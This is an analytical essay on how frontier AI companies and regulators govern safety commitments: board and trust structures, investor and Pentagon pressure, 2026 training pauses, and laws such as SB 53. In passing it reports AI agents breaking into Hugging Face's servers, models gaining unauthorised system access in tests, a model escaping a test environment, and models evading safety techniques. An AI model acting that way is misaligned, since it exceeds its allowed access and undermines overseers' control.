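Both accounts could be partly true. A company has good reason to protect some information even from an evaluator it invited, and a researcher may break a confidentiality rule while trying to help that evaluator. Settling the matter would require knowing what the three shared, what the rules allowed, and whether OpenAI had punished staff outside safety teams for similar conduct. Either way, other staff who work with outside evaluators now have reason to be more careful. OpenAI could reduce that effect by stating exactly what they may share.

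### Powers that would make oversight effective

Frimpong recommends judging oversight by whether it can affect a decision under pressure. The most direct way to give it that power is a veto. Ali and colleagues' interviewees wanted the authority to require changes before a launch, which would spare them from having to persuade each product manager. OpenAI said in September 2024 that its board's safety committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Most ethics teams have less power than that, but a veto helps only if its holder hears about problems in time and can use it without losing their job.

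A minimum review period would help with timing. Frimpong suggests fixed testing periods, checkpoints before each stage of a release, and protected time to resolve disagreements. The length has to suit the risk, since a week would have been too short to find the abilities that GPT-4's testers found after two months. A company also loses more by waiting when rivals are close, so it is likely to shorten the period when review is most needed, unless someone outside the product team has to approve the change. Starting review earlier can reduce this loss. Ali and colleagues' interviewees had better experiences when they joined a project at the design stage, because teams could still change direction without missing a launch.

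Staff who report to the board can bypass an executive who wants to launch. Metcalf and colleagues found that companies were unsure whether ethics staff should report to a technical executive, the top lawyer or the chief executive, all of whom are partly responsible for the company's commercial success. A board can take a longer view, but it may be unable to enforce its decisions despite its formal authority. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board did not cite a particular safety dispute, but the episode showed how difficult it can be for directors to overrule a chief executive whom staff and investors support.

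Staff who object also need protection. In Ali and colleagues' study, one man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to have to blow the whistle one day and saw nothing to protect him. Interviewees thought the risk was often greater for people from marginalised groups. In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements could cost former employees their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the provision.

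OpenAI's safety framework lets any employee raise concerns about possible violations and request a summary of test results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) still gave it only 25% for "speak-up culture" because the framework did not guarantee anonymity or freedom from retaliation. A company can offer these guarantees in a separate policy, and whistleblower laws may add some protection, but staff need to know about these protections before deciding whether to object.

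The four powers depend on each other. A safety team with a veto but only two days to test a model may never find a reason to object, and even with plenty of time, its members may keep quiet if they fear for their jobs. Companies could publish how many serious objections staff raised each year, how many led to a change or delay, and how many of the objectors still worked there a year later, so that outsiders could judge the combined effect.

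## What investors and military customers do to commitments

Investors and large customers can weaken a commitment without asking a company to drop it, because they influence how much it costs to keep. Even a safety team with a veto depends on a board that has to pay for computers and staff.

### How money reaches a commitment

Computing power is a frontier AI company's biggest bill. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts them at roughly $800 billion. Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. Anthropic warned investors that if it missed certain obligations, it could default on others and lose access to computing power. A company that paused would still owe these payments while giving up some of the growth meant to cover them.

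Anthropic could afford a short delay. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion left. But that would cover only about a sixth of its computing commitments, so a long pause would be much harder to finance.

Investors also expect very fast growth. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, but Mowshowitz called this "not good growth". He thought Anthropic's models had done poorly for a while compared with its rivals'. A company in that position has a reason to release its next model quickly.

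Directors' legal duties can add to the pressure. In Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Elon Musk's 2022 takeover of Twitter. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum.

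OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a legal form meant to avoid this problem. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This lets directors put safety ahead of profit but rarely requires it. Under Delaware law, they meet the duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and a sensible person could approve it. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

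Once a company lists its shares, investors can react to a safety decision within minutes. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors could value the stock less because of Anthropic's public benefit duty. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards might slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its most capable models. A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money and to pay staff in shares, even if shareholders cannot remove the directors.

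### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit, whose board controlled the subsidiary. The cap was meant to limit how much anyone could gain from winning the race to build powerful AI.

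As OpenAI needed more capital, investors made restructuring a condition of providing it. When SoftBank agreed in March 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, it disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. This is unusually direct evidence of investors changing a commitment, because under the contract OpenAI could lose up to $20 billion in funding by keeping its old structure.

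In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending its non-profit's control of the for-profit subsidiary and giving the non-profit shares instead. It abandoned that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states. On 28 October 2025, it completed a revised restructuring that removed the profit caps and turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

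Investors therefore got unlimited returns, but the foundation kept substantial powers:

- It appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them.
- Its Safety and Security Committee can demand extra safeguards or halt a release, even when a model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI agreed to this with Delaware's attorney general.

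The last of these is much stricter than the usual duty to balance several interests. The main weakness is that the foundation is not very separate from the company. When the restructuring took effect, every foundation director except Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. The foundation's wealth is also mostly in OpenAI shares, so it has its own reason to want the company to grow.

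The non-profit board's most dramatic use of its power over the company was its brief dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023. It is not publicly known whether the safety committee has ever stopped a release. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in late 2025 because the committee's proceedings are confidential.

### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Anthropic gave the power to choose directors to a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust holds a single share with no financial value, so its trustees do not gain from it when the company's share price rises. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, four of the trust's five seats were filled in October 2026. The trustees were a charity executive, the head of a national security think tank, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke,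 and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz considered the trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body".

The trust is entitled to choose a majority of the board, but a single vacancy was enough to remove that majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board before the share offering. The trust could fill four of the seven seats, but one of those had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, with the chief executive able to break a tie. The trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat, but as of early October it had not.

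The share offering changed how directors are chosen. Ortutay reports that the trust elects three directors and other shareholders elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders are expected to control must approve that director's appointment or removal. If the trust's three directors opposed a product launch and the other three supported it, the seventh would decide, and the trust could not replace that person on its own.

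The founders also gained their own special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters. Issuing more stock cannot dilute it. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportion as those of public shareholders. The share expires after 90 days in which fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. Anthropic told prospective investors that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

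According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, the extra votes were meant to protect the founders from outside shareholders. This protection makes it easier for the founders to accept lower profits for the sake of safety. The votes don't stop the founders from taking risks themselves, and Mowshowitz concluded that the founders could overrule the trust with the employees' support.

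Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, which weakens their financial motive but does not remove it. Lichtenberg put their holdings at about 240 million shares each. The remaining fifth would be worth about $4 billion per founder at the offering price of $83.

The table compares the two structures.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The foundation chooses all of them | The trust elects three, and the founders' votes decide three; the seventh needs the support of the trust and a committee the founders are expected to control |
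| Who can overrule a commercial decision | The company's board, or the foundation's safety committee on safety grounds | The board; the trust can act mainly by changing directors |
| Known use of the power | The board dismissed the chief executive in 2023 and soon reinstated him; the safety committee's record is confidential | The trust has appointed directors, but reports on the offering describe no case of it overturning a commercial decision |
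| Main weakness | The foundation and the company share most of their directors | The trust cannot secure a majority without the founders' cooperation |

OpenAI's safety committee has more formal power than Anthropic's trust because it can stop a particular release. According to Anthropic's filing, the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). A trustee who objected to a launch would have to persuade directors or replace them, which could take longer than the launch.

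Some of the trust's powers are hard to assess. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, said the trust could block major decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation also requires the company to notify the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. loops inferred that the notice gives the trust time to intervene through its directors.

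### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic published its share prospectus on 26 October 2026 and began trading on 19 November. Its risk section was nearly 70,000 words long, compared with fewer than 16,000 in Meta's. American companies have a legal reason to be thorough, because investors who were warned have a weaker case that the company misled them. The section's length is therefore weak evidence of how cautious Anthropic will be.

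In its S-1 filing, Anthropic presented weak safety as a threat to its business. It warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a disaster. The company disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It also told investors that its models were getting better at evading some safety techniques, so its ability to measure whether they behaved as intended "may decline", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

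Competition could make these problems worse. Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that the models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. AI's ability to improve AI is also a capability threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. If he is right, the company is asking investors to pay for progress towards something its own safety policy treats as a danger.

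Anthropic also told investors in its filing that restraint could cost it money, most clearly when describing its dispute with the Pentagon. But Mowshowitz thought the filing understated how much the company was willing to give up for safety. He also noted that Anthropic planned to give outside evaluators access whether or not other companies did, but would slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort. An investor could reasonably buy the shares without expecting Anthropic to pause alone.

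*Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026) reported that critics expected the listing to test Anthropic's commitment to safety. There is little evidence so far. Fortune reported that the shares fell below the offering price within a week but were about 45% above it on 4 December. Anthropic had announced its six-week model delay four days earlier, so the delay did not cause a collapse. Too many other factors were affecting the price to tell whether the delay had a smaller effect.

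### Google's weapons pledge

Google's 2018 principles, which followed the employee protests over Project Maven, ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury ...". On 4 February 2025, the company removed this pledge and its other exclusions, including the one on surveillance.

The new principles commit Google to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" meant to keep its work in line with its users' goals, social responsibility, and "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". An outsider could check a product against the old text by asking whether its main purpose was to injure people. Google could now build such a product as long as it judged its oversight to be appropriate.

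Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the new approach in a blog post. They described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead it. They also argued that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". AI, they wrote, had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people.

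The last point is a reason to update the principles, but not necessarily to drop the exclusion. The old wording already left room for general-purpose tools, and it had not kept Google out of military work. In December 2022, the Pentagon chose Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle to compete for cloud computing orders worth up to $9 billion in total.

The argument about democracies explains the change better, though it concerns competition between countries more than between companies. Google's American rivals had also been moving towards military work. OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024 and announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril that December. In November 2024, Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies, and Anthropic began offering Claude to them through the software company Palantir. If Google had kept its pledge, it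 would have been turning down work that several competitors were willing to consider.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Google, OpenAI and xAI received contracts of up to the same value. Anthropic's usage rules for Claude still applied, so at that point a company could work with the military without giving up its limits on use.

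The disagreement came when Anthropic and the Pentagon negotiated over wider use of Claude. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

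Anthropic's limits were narrower than Google's old pledge. Dario Amodei said in February 2026 that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might eventually be important for national defence. The Pentagon said it had no intention of using Claude for either of the purposes Anthropic had ruled out. It objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out.

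After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which restricted the military's use of Claude and stopped defence contractors from using it on Pentagon work.

The $200 million contract was worth about 1% of what Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026. The designation threatened far more revenue, because many companies that buy AI also work for the Pentagon. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court cases ended, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

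Anthropic's rivals accepted broader terms. xAI had agreed to all lawful uses days before the deadline, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Trump's order. OpenAI said that existing law, technical controls and its own staff's involvement would prevent the two uses that worried Anthropic. After the backlash from customers and employees, it added wording against domestic surveillance of Americans. Google agreed to "any lawful purpose" later that spring.

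Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one supply chain risk designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge also found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. According to Nolan, the court held that the government had violated the company's right to free speech.

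On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026; ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see the continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk. Judge Neomi Rao agreed, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The court found "ample support" for the designation (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

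The two rulings concerned different legal powers, so the appeals court did not overturn the San Francisco ruling. By the time it published its prospectus, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. For now, a company that refuses a military customer's terms cannot count on the courts to protect it from the consequences.

### Whether a waiting rival made the difference

A company does not always give in when a rival is ready to take a contract. Anthropic knew that xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms and refused them anyway. Its founders had not yet received their special voting share, so it cannot explain the refusal. The contract's small size and the company's reputation for safety may have made refusing easier.

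Google had rivals willing to do military work in both 2018 and 2025, but it made opposite choices. In October 2018, it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, which Amazon and Microsoft also wanted. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles, though it also lacked some of the necessary government certifications. Competition alone therefore cannot explain why it dropped its weapons pledge in 2025. By then, its employees had lost much of their bargaining power, and a new American administration had taken office two weeks before the change.

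It is harder to say what Google would have done in 2025 without competitors. Hassabis and Manyika gave competition as a reason, but a company can cite competition to justify something it already wanted to do. Internal forecasts of the military sales Google would lose by keeping the pledge would be much better evidence.

Competition may have affected the Pentagon more than Anthropic. Until early 2026, Claude was the only frontier model available on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon pressed Anthropic hardest as other companies were agreeing to supply those networks. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered in January that AI contracts should allow any lawful use, so the Pentagon might have made the same demand of a sole supplier, but its threat would have been much harder to carry out without a replacement.

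OpenAI's case suggests that the companies might have achieved more by negotiating together. OpenAI had publicly backed Anthropic's position, and the Pentagon accepted some extra wording from OpenAI after the two had signed their deal. But each company negotiated alone, and Anthropic was punished for holding out. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had also insisted on Anthropic's two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or go without the best American models.

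## Cases in which companies held back at a cost

Semafor reported that around the time Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind were both suggesting that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators. By the end of the year, OpenAI and Anthropic had each slowed down alone anyway, though only for weeks. Whether this is evidence against a collective action problem depends on how much the companies lost by delaying.

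### A test for costly restraint

A delay is good evidence of restraint if the company gave up something measurable (such as money or time), its rivals did not have to do the same, and the product or plan was otherwise ready. The last condition matters because every company postpones unfinished work and could give safety as the reason. The table applies these conditions to four cases from 2026.

| Case | What the company gave up | Could rivals carry on? | Was it otherwise ready? |
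|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds general access to its Mythos-class models until June | Sales to most customers | Yes | Yes, for selected partners |
| OpenAI pauses some training in August | At least two weeks of training, plus computing power for monitoring | Yes | No, its monitoring had gaps |
| OpenAI rules out a share offering in 2026 | Money from new shareholders | Yes, and Anthropic listed in November | Doubtful, given its losses |
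| Anthropic delays training its next model in November | At least six weeks | Yes | Hard to tell from outside |

### Limited access to Mythos

Anthropic did not release its powerful Mythos-class Claude models to the general public until June 2026. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now release some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

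Of the four cases, this one best meets the readiness condition, since a model that partners can use is finished enough to sell. The cost is harder to measure, because Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else while it waited but may have postponed much of that revenue rather than lost it. Limiting access reduces both the number of people who could misuse a model and the computing power needed to run it, so a company short of chips might make the same decision as a cautious one.

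### OpenAI's training pause in August

OpenAI confirmed on 18 August that it had slowed its training. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it attributed the slowdown to the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Sam Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

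*“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a two-week pause in training at OpenAI. The company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on its latest models intended for release. It then resumed some of the work but kept its largest planned run on hold, using smaller runs to study how the models behaved. It also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would need about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered.

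A safety framework may have helped cause this pause. According to 杨 in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, a Critical rating under the framework requires safeguards during development, not just before release. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said some of the new protections went beyond what the framework required, so it cannot explain everything OpenAI did.

OpenAI's pause does not meet the readiness condition, because the company was repairing a failure. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI already had tools for detecting what a model intended to do, but had not used them in the test that went wrong because it had underestimated the system. OpenAI also had legal and commercial reasons to stop, since its software had just broken into another firm's servers.

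Despite the pause, Altman expected to release new models soon, and GPT-6 Astra was already in use by 11 September. He said the pause would affect later releases, but executives did not estimate the delay.

Anthropic, by contrast, had said four days before OpenAI's announcement that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It did pause some training after its own models took unauthorised actions, but had resumed most of it by 1 September. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April.

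### The statements of 12 September

On 12 September, the heads of four leading AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another. Amodei (2026) began the exchange at 10 a.m. New York time with *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because OpenAI's agents had shown in the Hugging Face incident how badly a large group of them could behave. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

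Amodei also explained why he had not supported a slowdown in 2023. He argued that researchers could have done little with the extra time because models were then too weak to show the dangerous behaviour that needed study. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he thought another year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

Under his plan, the only step Anthropic committed to by itself was to admit embedded evaluators. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Limits on the speed of development would depend on agreement between companies, and he called some forms of such agreement "legally challenging" without government support.

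Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, recorded the replies. Elon Musk, whose SpaceX now owns the former xAI, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. None of the replies, as Berkowitz quotes them, included a date, a speed or a promise to delay anything.

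The companies' conduct since then has varied:

- **Anthropic** began working with embedded evaluators and delayed its next model in November.
- **OpenAI** reportedly stopped work on its most capable models again on 20 September, after a model escaped a test environment. This comes from SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), which carries automated summaries of a report in The Verge, so the details need caution. In October, Altman took staff through three proposals for pacing that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. By mid-November the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra.
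- **Google** climbed quickly on Artificial Analysis' index that autumn, which does not look like a slower pace.
- **SpaceX** had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, so Musk's endorsement was a change of position, but his brief reply committed the company to nothing.

### OpenAI's delayed share offering

In an interview with Fortune released the same day, Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026. He said the company had too much safety work to do and would be better off doing it while private. It would then avoid a stock market reaction to each delay.

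The decision may have cost OpenAI money that it could have raised in a share offering and spent on computing power. It also let a rival, Anthropic, reach public investors first with its own offering in November.

But OpenAI may not have been ready to go public. Its revenue grew 18% between the first and second quarters, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, according to 刘. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was more than $11.5 billion, and the comparison disappointed some of OpenAI's investors. A company in that position might postpone an offering to get a better price, regardless of what its safety work required. Altman's statement is therefore weak evidence of restraint. It would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had abandoned firm plans for an offering.

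### What Anthropic paused in November

News reports described Anthropic's announcement of 30 November differently. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, called it a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also listed pausing model launches among the company's voluntary practices.

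The six-week figure refers only to the pretraining of Anthropic's next model, the early stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that Anthropic delayed this stage "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

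According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Anthropic planned to use the six weeks to fix security flaws, build restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, replace outside software with its own, and remove flawed material from its training data.

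*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the delay will end in January only if Anthropic itself is satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. The company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, Nolan reports, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. These transfers may be a greater sacrifice than the delay, because the dozens who had already moved did so indefinitely.

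Anthropic also promised to try a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law setting this period at 60 to 90 days.

Neither Nolan nor Lotz mentions a rival matching the delay or the waiting period, though both were writing on the day of the announcement.

### How much time the delay buys

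Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated a much smaller effect on safety. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours pausing AI research. The group's model suggests that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low.

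The two views are compatible because a company can lose most of six weeks on one product while its researchers keep finding better methods to use when training resumes. On Lifland's figures, a delay in training postpones dangerous capabilities by only about 5% to 7% of its length. The six weeks could still be valuable if Anthropic uses them to make its models much harder to steal.

Lifland thought the 14-day waiting period would matter more if Anthropic continued it. He estimated that doing so would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. He estimated that the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants written into law would delay AI research automation by about two months and office work automation by three and a half to five months. These forecasts are very uncertain.

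Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered a 14-day waiting period hopelessly inadequate. He imagined six more generations of Claude after AI began improving itself in earnest. The waiting periods would total 12 weeks, which is very little time to learn how to control such systems.

### Amodei's defence of Anthropic's record

The November delay was part of a broader argument about whether Anthropic accepts commercial losses for its principles. Amodei writes that the company has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He had already published a list of commercially costly choices after criticism from Nathan Calvin, of the AI policy group Encode.

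In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the short term, and sometimes does not. He adds that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders cannot easily see.

A list of sacrifices shows that a company can put its mission first, but not how often it does. Measuring that would require a list of the decisions in which safety and revenue conflicted, including those in which the company chose revenue. Critics could add the end of Anthropic's pause commitment, and Anthropic could add its refusal of the Pentagon's terms. The Pentagon case is especially useful because the government imposed the consequences in public, so nobody has to rely on Anthropic's account of what it gave up.

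### Other explanations for holding back

A shortage of computing power is a more plausible explanation for OpenAI's restraint than for Anthropic's. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much capacity, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. At about the same time, Altman was talking to staff about a joint slowdown. Pausing a training run costs a company less if it can use the chips to serve paying customers. However, OpenAI had also added monitoring that used a lot of computing power, which a company would be unlikely to do if it only wanted to save chips.

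Online sceptics raised related doubts about both companies. 刘 quotes some who suspected that AI companies would start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a false claim. Records of how Anthropic used its chips before and during the delay would be better evidence, and embedded evaluators could check them.

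Concern for its reputation could explain some of the statements Anthropic made before its share offering. The company raised $65 billion in late May. In June, it called for a coordinated pause and warned that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", Quartz (2026) reported. Trent (2026) argued in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Anthropic's warnings of disaster were effectively its marketing, and that slowing frontier AI development would protect it from competitors.

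The November delay came after the offering, so it could not have raised the price Anthropic received for those shares. It may still have helped repair the company's reputation. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day the shares began trading, and several prominent safety researchers had broken with it in recent months.

Investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss. The shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh. The delay may not have caused the rise, because there were also rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. But if shareholders reward delays, a company gives up less by holding back than it would in simple models of a race.

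Waiting six weeks would use up less than half of the three-month gap that Raschka measured between the best Chinese open-weight model and the best public closed models. But Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was small enough to disappear in that time. If OpenAI's own pauses had delayed it by a similar amount of time, Anthropic could have waited without losing much of its lead.

Fear of regulation was strongest in September. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

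David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, it would show that their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour.

Anthropic partly met that challenge in November by delaying a model before any law required it. It also accepted a 14-day waiting period for itself while asking for a legal one at least four times as long. This gap could support Sacks's suspicion, but it is also what one would expect from a collective action problem, since a company loses less ground by waiting if its rivals have to wait too. Amodei's proposed waiting period would apply only to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would mainly affect the leading companies, including his own, whereas rules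 designed to keep out competitors would burden smaller developers more.

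## Laws, courts and outside evaluators

Anthropic can end its 14-day waiting period whenever it likes, as it ended its pause commitment. A promise is harder to drop once somebody outside the company can penalise the company for breaking it. A law can require companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. A court can penalise a company for misleading people about safety, and a customer or public official can write the promise into a contract. Outside inspectors can also check whether the company is doing what it said. Inspection carries no penalty of its own, but laws, courts and contracts work badly without it because somebody has to discover a breach before anyone can punish it.

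### Laws that make frameworks compulsory

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It was the first state law specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York followed with the RAISE Act in December 2025, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with such a law. The European Union regulates the same companies through its AI Act, and they can sign a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show how they comply.

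| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model; most duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Providers of general-purpose models; the Code's safety chapter is for the most capable, presumed to be those that took more than 10^25 operations to train |
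| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a transparency report with each new frontier model | A safety framework; they must also report incidents to the state within 72 hours | A summary of training data; signatories send their safety frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office, and publish summaries where necessary |
| What counts as a breach | Missing documents or incident reports, misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or failure to follow the company's own framework | Failure to submit required reports, or false statements | Breaking the AI Act; departing from the Code is not a breach in itself |
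| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

California lets each company design its own safety practices and has the government check them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before legislators commit to detailed rules that might soon be out of date. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) acknowledges that transparency is not enough and that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

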